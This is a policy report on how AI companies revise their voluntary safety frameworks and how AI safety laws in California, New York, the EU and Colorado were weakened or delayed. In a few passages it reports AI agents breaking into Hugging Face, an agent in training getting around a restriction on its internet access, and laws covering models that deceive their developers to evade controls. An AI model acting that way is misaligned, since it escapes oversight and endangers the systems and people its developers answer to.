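In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company wrote its own framework, so it decided how precise this promise would be.

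Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

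Vague wording also makes it hard to tell when a company has broken its promise. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on the role of internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific without clear justification, but did not measure how common such revisions were.

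### How often companies revise without saying so

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides that measurement. The study collected every retrievable public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, along with the announcements and change logs explaining the companies' revisions. It then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the duty was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn of the change and its direction.

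On the strict standard, companies did not disclose 252 of 392 material changes (64%). In 134 of these cases, the company mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without saying what had happened to it. Microsoft, for example, mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" in its change log, but did not say that framework reviews would take place at least every twelve months instead of every six. On the lenient standard, which counts such partial mentions as disclosure, 30% of changes were undisclosed.

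| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict standard | Silent, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
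| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs are from xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so no rate could be calculated for them. In June 2026 xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a particular test, and replaced it with a general statement about acceptable risk. Companies also replaced nine files without changing their version numbers. In one of them, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models its framework covers.

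Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes the 173 new commitments the companies added, so it does not show that the frameworks shrank overall. If the additions count as gains, the changes that increased what companies promised slightly outnumber those that reduced it, at roughly 250 to 230. This count does not measure the importance of each change, and a new promise to publish a report does not make up for a lost promise to withhold a dangerous model.

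Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the gap nearly disappears, at 33% and 30%. Companies thus mentioned the affected subject about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to say what had changed when they weakened a promise. For example, when Google DeepMind removed the phrase "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

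Zhu considers two explanations for what change logs leave out. The first is that the people who write them may record the themes they meant to revise and overlook individual commitments. This would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakened commitments go unmentioned more often. The second fits the pattern better and draws on research on organisations that display their good practices to outsiders and say less about what they have relaxed. The pattern does not prove that companies intend to hide anything, since the staff who write the logs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

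The study's main weakness is that the person who designed the rules and settled the disputed cases also had a hypothesis about the result. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and no second human coded the documents. Anthropic is also one of the companies studied and had more material changes than any other, though the share of weakenings is still 67% without it.

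The models' coding closely matched the final coding on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger. On whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, two newer models had agreement scores of about 0.6, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Rechecking the disputed cases reduced the share of changes that companies did not mention at all (the lenient rate) from 53% to 30%, but the share they did not fully explain (the strict rate) fell only from 67% to 64%. The conclusion that companies fail to explain most changes fully is therefore fairly stable, but the share they do not mention at all is much less certain.

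The sample behind the study's overall rate also leaves out Anthropic's best-documented revisions, including five for which the company published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Nobody has made a similar count for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusual.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known weakening of a safety framework was public. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. Earlier versions had already changed that commitment.

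| Version | If safeguards were not ready | If rivals were less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training or delay new models | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 to 2.2, from October 2024 | It would act promptly to reduce the risk and could use interim measures that gave the same assurance; version 2.2 still required a pause in training in some cases | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection |
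| 3.0, February 2026 | It would delay a highly capable model only in certain competitive situations | The commitment itself depends on what rivals do |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still requires a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its leading competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's protection is worse than theirs. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners would probably be greatest.

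The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protection of model weights against the most capable state attackers, for example, is now only a recommendation. In return, Anthropic promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments. Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers an exceptionally capable model and the public version omits important information.

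Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the strictest safeguards alone, since a report by the research organisation RAND had found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

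The new policy adds that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also argued that rigid commitments can lead a company to focus on the wrong risks. He did credit the old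 policy with getting many departments to cooperate on defences against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

Anthropic lists the political climate among its reasons for the change, which fits the prediction that a promise loses value as the threat of a law recedes. But Karnofsky, who had been pushing for the change for about a year, says it was mainly a response to design flaws and that the poor prospects for regulation were not news to him. The withdrawal is therefore consistent with the theory of self-regulation, but only weak evidence for it.

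Critics answered that other people had relied on the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that breaking it would make it harder for companies and governments to coordinate in future. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

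Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed revisions and made an exception in case rivals were careless. Mowshowitz replies that the exception in version 2 applied if a rival reached a threshold first, so that Anthropic would add little to the danger. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may be the first to reach it. He and Habryka still preferred an open withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep, but they object that Anthropic gained trust from a commitment it later described as a mistake.

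In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they first reacted negatively to the policy but came to view it more favourably. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and they value the new risk reports. They also doubt that the company would ever have paused. But they argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable and then justifying the model's release would not have the same effect. They add that a company that believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation.

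The change counts as erosion under the three questions for telling erosion from revision, though it is a relatively open case. Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened those it had promised for more dangerous models. Some of its reasons, such as the ambiguous biology tests, are specific enough for outsiders to check. Its argument about competitors explains the decision but doesn't show that the public is as well protected. There is no sign that anyone outside the company asked for the change.

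Anthropic's disclosure was also incomplete. Zhu counts 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and Anthropic's account omitted 27 of them even by the lenient standard. One omitted change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu also classifies the October 2024 softening of the pause commitment as silent. In the change log at the time, Anthropic said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

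### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system at either level without comparable protection. OpenAI disclosed the clause in its change log.

OpenAI attached conditions to the clause when it announced the framework. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge any adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

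These conditions restrain OpenAI, but they do not stop standards from falling step by step. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model with no safeguards. A second relaxes its own safeguards, reasoning that criminals can already use the first model. A third can then cite both to justify doing the same. The second and third may each be right that they add little to the danger, but the public ends up with three poorly protected systems. A company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges for itself whether the conditions are met.

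The risk is greater if several companies have such clauses. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, also from 2025, lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of models competitors have already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards decline across the whole industry. None of this shows that OpenAI has used its clause.

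Other parts of the same revision received less notice. OpenAI had promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but version 2 left outside testing to the company's discretion. Under a footnote, models adapted from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Neither provision is among the twelve items in the change log. Of the 32 existing commitments that OpenAI materially changed, Zhu classifies 30 as weaker or removed.

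Companies can make revisions like OpenAI's and Anthropic's without lobbying because legislators don't vote on them, so lobbying registers don't record them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. California law now requires large developers to publish such changes with a justification, but the justification does not have to list every commitment that changed.

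Lobbying may still matter indirectly. If companies or their trade associations make a binding law less likely, they also remove one reason for keeping a voluntary promise. Companies that did not lobby can benefit too. This reasoning follows from the theory of self-regulation, and neither revision provides direct evidence for it.

### The pauses and pledges of 2026

In the second half of 2026, several companies became more cautious. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its models and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader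 pause after an agent in training got around a restriction on its internet access.

Anthropic paused some of its work six months after withdrawing its general commitment to pause. A promise does not guarantee caution, and a company can act cautiously without one. But the pauses were voluntary, so the companies could end them when they chose. The pauses also followed incidents, whereas the original commitment was meant to stop development before a dangerous model caused harm.

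In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Such access could address a weakness in both the White House commitments and the safety frameworks, because outsiders would no longer depend entirely on what a company decides to publish. Its value depends on what the evaluators are allowed to see, who can dismiss them, and whether they are allowed to publish their findings.

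The White House accord of 29 September has more signatories than the evaluator pledge, but it has no legal force. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. If the experiments by Malhotra and his co-authors apply to AI, a pledge that covers most of the leading American companies could weaken support for a binding law even if the companies do little to carry it out.

By December 2026, the companies had clearly carried out only the pauses, and the evidence for those came mainly from the companies themselves. It is unclear whether outside evaluators had begun work at either company, or whether the accord's signatories had appointed the external auditors they promised. The companies made all the pledges within eleven weeks of the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, when public attention gave them a strong reason to do so.

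## How AI safety bills were weakened before passage and delayed after it

Legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, so outsiders can see when a provision was removed, though not always who wanted it removed. The best record for frontier AI comes from California and New York. Legislators in both states considered bills that would have required developers to prevent harm, but the resulting laws mainly require them to disclose what they do.

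### SB 1047, California's first attempt

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to DLA Piper's *California’s SB-1047* (2024), the bill required developers of advanced models to make safety determinations before training and to report safety incidents. It also created a state Frontier Model Division to oversee these developers and imposed civil penalties for violations.

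The April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set a demanding test. A developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out that a model had a hazardous capability, such as helping somebody kill many people with a biological weapon. If so, it certified this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it could train the model only if it had a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down, and only if no unreasonable risk remained.

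In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed an exemption from the main duties and added a requirement for outside audits starting in 2028. Its staff argued in *SB 1047* (2024) that the duties were not onerous because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and because the required risk assessments resembled what developers said they already did.

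Wiener then weakened the bill in August, two weeks before the final votes. The table compares the bill before those amendments, the version the California Legislature sent to the governor, and SB 53, the law California adopted a year later.

| Provision | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" against unreasonable risk; damages available | No general duty of care; developers must follow their own published framework |
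| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Same duty, but no explicit power for courts to order a shutdown | No duty |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, without waiting for harm | Same | Within 15 days; several types of incident count only after harm |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's development cost excluding labour, then 30% | 10% of the cost of computing power, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent risk | $1 million per violation |

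The vetoed bill would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue.

### Who asked for the August changes

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained the amendments on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He says the Frontier Model Division was removed because stakeholders worried about institutional overhead. Wiener also dropped a rule requiring developers and cloud providers to charge uniform prices, after start-ups and larger companies objected to it. The limit on penalties was a response to a concern about premature enforcement.

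Calvin does not say who raised that concern, but Lovely's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* identifies it as Anthropic's biggest request. The company had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It preferred a "deterrence model", in which each developer would write its own safety plan and share liability for a catastrophe if its plan had fallen short of best practice. Wiener largely agreed. According to Michael Cohen, a safety researcher whom Lovely cites, Anthropic also asked for weaker whistleblower protections, optional audits and the removal of cloud providers' checks on their customers, but did not get them.

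It is harder to say how much protection the amendments removed. Cohen thought lawyers would still persuade most companies to comply before any harm occurred. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* concludes that the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care probably made safety less rigorous and increased legal certainty. Other amendments strengthened the bill by requiring developers to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, and auditors to follow binding rules.

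Wiener also removed the perjury clause after Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail under the bill. Brookings lists this claim among the misrepresentations. The clause mattered little in practice, because existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied, but its removal suggests that an inaccurate objection can change a bill.

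Some critics had objected to the bill's drafting, not to regulation itself. Samuel Hammond, a think tank fellow who once opposed the bill, called the amended version very reasonable. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said the changes further addressed his main concerns. Their reactions suggest that the amendments fixed real faults as well as pleasing the industry.

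### The veto

Public attention does not appear to have been low when Wiener made these concessions. More than 150 organisations and individuals had opposed the bill, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the dispute drew national and some international coverage. This fits Schattschneider's account of political conflict better than Culpepper's. The Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, so the industry was losing in the legislature and had reason to draw more people into the dispute.

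Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a risky setting, and he asked for a policy with a firmer scientific basis.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a very high computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. His objection that SB 1047 left out smaller models applies at least as strongly to SB 53. He therefore probably vetoed SB 1047 more because it was strict than because of this omission, although he had received a scientific report between the two decisions.

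Lobbying is only one possible explanation for his reluctance. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued publicly that the bill would harm academic research and open-source development. However, she had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, so the academic and commercial objections overlapped. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also urged a veto. Lovely reports that one of them, Zoe Lofgren, had accepted hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology companies and investors. Lofgren also represents much of Silicon Valley, so donations and her constituents' interests both gave her reason to oppose the bill.

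Newsom may also have feared losing investment. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto and called technology the "crown jewel" of California's economy. A governor who believes this may side with AI companies even if they never meet with him or donate to him. Lobbying registers do not record the influence that companies gain from this fear.

### SB 53 and the end of the audits

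After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other experts to lead a working group on frontier models. Their June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on it. The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks but let them choose the content.

In July 2025 an Assembly committee approved the bill 9–0 and strengthened it over the industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The committee added yearly audits of whether developers followed their own frameworks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the audits would start only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

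The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. By the time the bill returned in September, legislators had removed it and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. A state department would instead recommend changes to the legislature. This makes the law more prone to drift, because only a new bill can now change the definition.

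The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", but did not say which request led to each cut. In a joint letter, three opponents (the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group) welcomed the recent amendments but still called the $1 million penalty excessive. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, but did not get them.

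They also complained that the bill ignored small companies capable of building dangerous models. A change on the committee's list had just raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which leaves out more companies. So at least one concession to "the opposition" went against what these groups said they wanted. Letters and memos might show who did want it, but the San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit newsroom, reports that Wiener's office did not answer its records request and that legislative officials refused to release the documents. California law exempts lawmakers' correspondence from disclosure.

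Pressure from opponents is a better explanation for why the audits were dropped than expert advice or a shortage of auditors. The working group had emphasised independent evaluation, and the 2030 start date already allowed for the shortage. Wiener also needed a signature from a governor who had vetoed his previous bill, which probably strengthened the opponents' pressure.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It wrote that disclosure was better than the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates" and warned that without a law, developers might reduce their safety programmes to compete. It had also spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill, according to the Public Press. The law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks, as Anthropic did five months after Newsom signed it.

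The September changes came closer to quiet politics than those of 2024. Legislators amended the bill on the Assembly floor on 5 September, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records, and sent it back to committee for a hearing on 11 September. The transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) shows that the chair allowed two main witnesses on each side, with two minutes each. The committee's staff noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The staff openly listed the cuts before the final vote, but few people outside the dispute had much chance to react.

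### From early warning to a record of harm

The least visible change to SB 53, and perhaps the most important, narrowed the incidents that developers must report. In July the bill counted any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text Newsom signed, counts a theft only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The July text also covered loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or property damage, but the signed text leaves out property damage.

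If the state learns of a theft at once, it can warn possible targets and try to recover the files. A report that arrives only after somebody has used the model to hurt people helps investigators but cannot prevent that harm.

The Public Press says this turned an early warning system into documentation after a disaster. That is accurate for stolen weights and loss of control, but not for the whole law. A developer must still report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

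Another provision adds little early warning. It requires a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, it does not restore the duty to report the theft of model weights alone.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the gap. There is no sign that it physically injured anybody, so the clause on loss of control would not have required a report. The clause on deception might have, depending on how a regulator judged the agents' behaviour and the purpose of the test. SB 1047 would have been much easier to apply to the attack, because it would have covered a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

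### New York copies the change

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a stronger reporting rule. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, treated the theft of model weights as reportable even if no one was injured. Gounardes's spokesman told the Public Press that they considered a theft "enough of a red flag."

In New York, a governor can delay a decision on a bill until the end of the year and then sign it on condition that legislators later amend it. The details of negotiations over such amendments are not public. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 under such a deal. Its sponsors introduced the agreed amendment in January, and it later became law.

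| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As agreed on signature |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Reportable without harm | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Release of unsafe models | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | March 2026 | January 2027 |

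The provisions that New York took from California match California's by about 95%, according to the Public Press. Hochul's office also announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which the original bill did not contain. The new office is a gain, but it will receive fewer early reports than the original bill would have produced.

The changes followed a large campaign. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors had set up Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million. It donated to Hochul's re-election campaign, ran advertisements and attacked Bores, who later lost his race for Congress. American Innovators Network, also backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's deadline. It also sent New Yorkers text messages warning of lost jobs and less innovation.

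Gounardes told the Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He also confirmed that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach to incident reports. His account connects the campaign to the negotiations but does not show that the campaign changed the governor's mind.

The donations are hard to interpret because both sides raised money for Hochul. In October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that drew AI experts and engineers and raised nearly $250,000 for her campaign. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, who backs Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC.

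Hochul may simply have wanted the two states' rules to match, so that developers could follow one set. This would explain why New York copied so much of California's wording, including parts that hardly affect safety. But she accepted a 72-hour deadline where California allows 15 days, so she could also have departed from California's rules on stolen weights. The White House had also ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws eight days before she signed, which gave her another reason to avoid a stricter law.

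The campaign in New York drew attention to the bill. In one poll, 84% of respondents supported it, as did 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received. But Hochul and the bill's sponsors negotiated in private, and the sponsors' press release about the signing did not mention the deal. A resident who followed the news could easily have concluded that the bill had passed intact.

After California weakened its definition, Hochul could ask for the same text and present it as a rule that another Democratic state had already adopted. Newsom soon boasted that New York had followed California's approach. An industry that wins a change in one state may therefore need less effort to win it in the next.

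### Pressure on the EU AI Act

European lawmakers resisted industry lobbying more successfully on the most capable models than on other systems. The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI argued to EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, TIME reported the following year. The final act does not classify such systems as inherently high-risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied their governments for lighter rules. The other negotiators did not accept pure self-regulation, and the act imposes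 binding duties on these models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The dispute then moved to the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with those duties. Independent experts drafted it with input from about a thousand participants. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that the large developers had better access to the drafters than civil society groups did. The Commission published the code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Refusal does not exempt a company from the act, so Meta must show its compliance another way.

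In the same month, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main duties. The Commission said at first that there would be no pause, but in November 2025 it proposed one for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU technology law. The part on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties would have begun.

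| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-made intimate imagery and child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

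The Commission's main argument for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. These standards translate general duties, such as accuracy and human oversight, into specifications that a company can test. European standards bodies were due to finish them in 2025 but fell behind, which outsiders can verify. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet the duties without the expected guidance, and small firms would probably have found this hardest.

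Missing standards explain only part of the decision. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were complete, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed, which gives companies certainty but delays the duties even if the standards are ready early. Fear of losing investment also mattered. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank and author of an influential report on European competitiveness, had called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

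The delay is therefore partly a response to an administrative failure and partly a success for the companies that had asked for it. People who apply for jobs or loans lose protection for at least sixteen months.

### Identifiable victims

The Commission had not proposed the new bans. Parliament and the member states added them to the Omnibus, the same act that delayed the high-risk duties, after an international scandal in January 2026. Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced sexualised images of real women and children without their consent.

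Victims of such images can recognise themselves, describe what happened and appear in the news, whereas someone rejected for a job by biased software may never learn that software made the decision. This difference probably helps explain why lawmakers created a protection against the images but postponed one against biased software. Similarly, parents of harmed children are more effective opponents than households that each lose a few dollars.

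The bans were also easier to adopt. Few established companies would publicly defend a product that makes intimate images of people without their consent, and a ban doesn't depend on the same technical standards as the high-risk duties. Lawmakers might have added the bans for these reasons even if the victims had been harder to identify.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on time, although the risks that justify them, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, had no known victims who could campaign for the powers. Readiness explains the timing better than pressure from victims. The companies had already been subject to the duties for a year, the code of practice was finished, and the AI Office had staff. The rules also affected a small number of developers, most of them American, whereas the high-risk duties fell on employers, banks and manufacturers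 throughout Europe.

Attention to AI was not low while the Omnibus went through Parliament, but the scandal directed it towards images. Culpepper would expect organised business to influence details like the starting date for checks on hiring software. No available measure shows how many Europeans knew about the delay, so his theory is plausible here but has not been directly tested.

### Colorado's act, replaced before it began

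Colorado's AI Act of 2024 resembled Europe's rules on high-risk AI more than California's laws on frontier models. It required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it reluctantly, according to Pluribus News, and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect.

Colorado legislators could not agree on how to divide responsibility between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them. In August 2025, in a special session mainly about the state budget, they postponed the start of the state's AI Act to June 2026. They replaced the act before that date with a law based on notices, so its original duties never applied.

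Technology companies had lobbied against the act, but many of its critics were ordinary employers and other users of AI, and the governor had acknowledged drafting faults from the start. Colorado is therefore weaker evidence than SB 53 for the influence of a few AI firms. The budget session probably drew attention away from the delay, although the act was well known among businesses and state politicians. The delay gave opponents another regular session to replace the act, and legislators replaced it before anyone could observe what the original duties cost or whom they protected.

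## Federal orders and the attempt to override state law

An AI company that loses in a state legislature can ask the federal government to override the result. Congress can do so by passing a law. A president has less power over the states but can sue them, withhold some of their federal money, and cancel federal safety duties that an earlier president created.

### Why the losing side changes venue

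In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call any institution that can make an authoritative decision on an issue, such as a committee, agency, court or state government, a "policy venue". Venues have different members and rules, so a proposal that fails in one can pass in another. People who lose therefore look for a venue where they expect to do better, and often describe the issue differently to suit it. Opponents of American nuclear power, for example, made little progress with the federal commission and congressional committee that promoted it. They did better when they turned to courts, state governments and other committees, and presented reactors as a danger instead of a source of cheap energy.

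Schattschneider's theory does not easily explain why AI companies would take their dispute with the states to the larger national arena. Venue shifting offers a reason, since the companies may care more about who decides than about how many people are watching. Members of Congress are more likely than state legislators to be persuaded that a safety law helps China.

In Congress, a change that would struggle to pass on its own has a better chance in a must-pass bill, one that leaders of both parties want to finish by a deadline, such as a bill funding the government or the armed forces. These bills are long, and a member who objects to one clause may have to oppose the whole bill, as happened with the swaps push-out rule in 2014. The clause loses this protection if any member can force a separate vote on it. Must-pass bills can also carry stricter rules. In November 2026, according to Lau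 and colleagues, members of both parties wanted to use the annual defence bill to tighten controls on AI chip exports.

### Executive Order 14110 and what outlived it

President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry's role in national defence, to require reports from AI developers. The text in the Federal Register (2023) covers companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security. These companies had to tell the government about:

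- their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who held the model weights and how they were secured;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously, including tests of whether it could help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or copy itself.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. These provisions gave the government information but no power to stop a model's release.

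Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the Commerce Department had proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The revocation therefore ended a regular reporting system that the government was still building.

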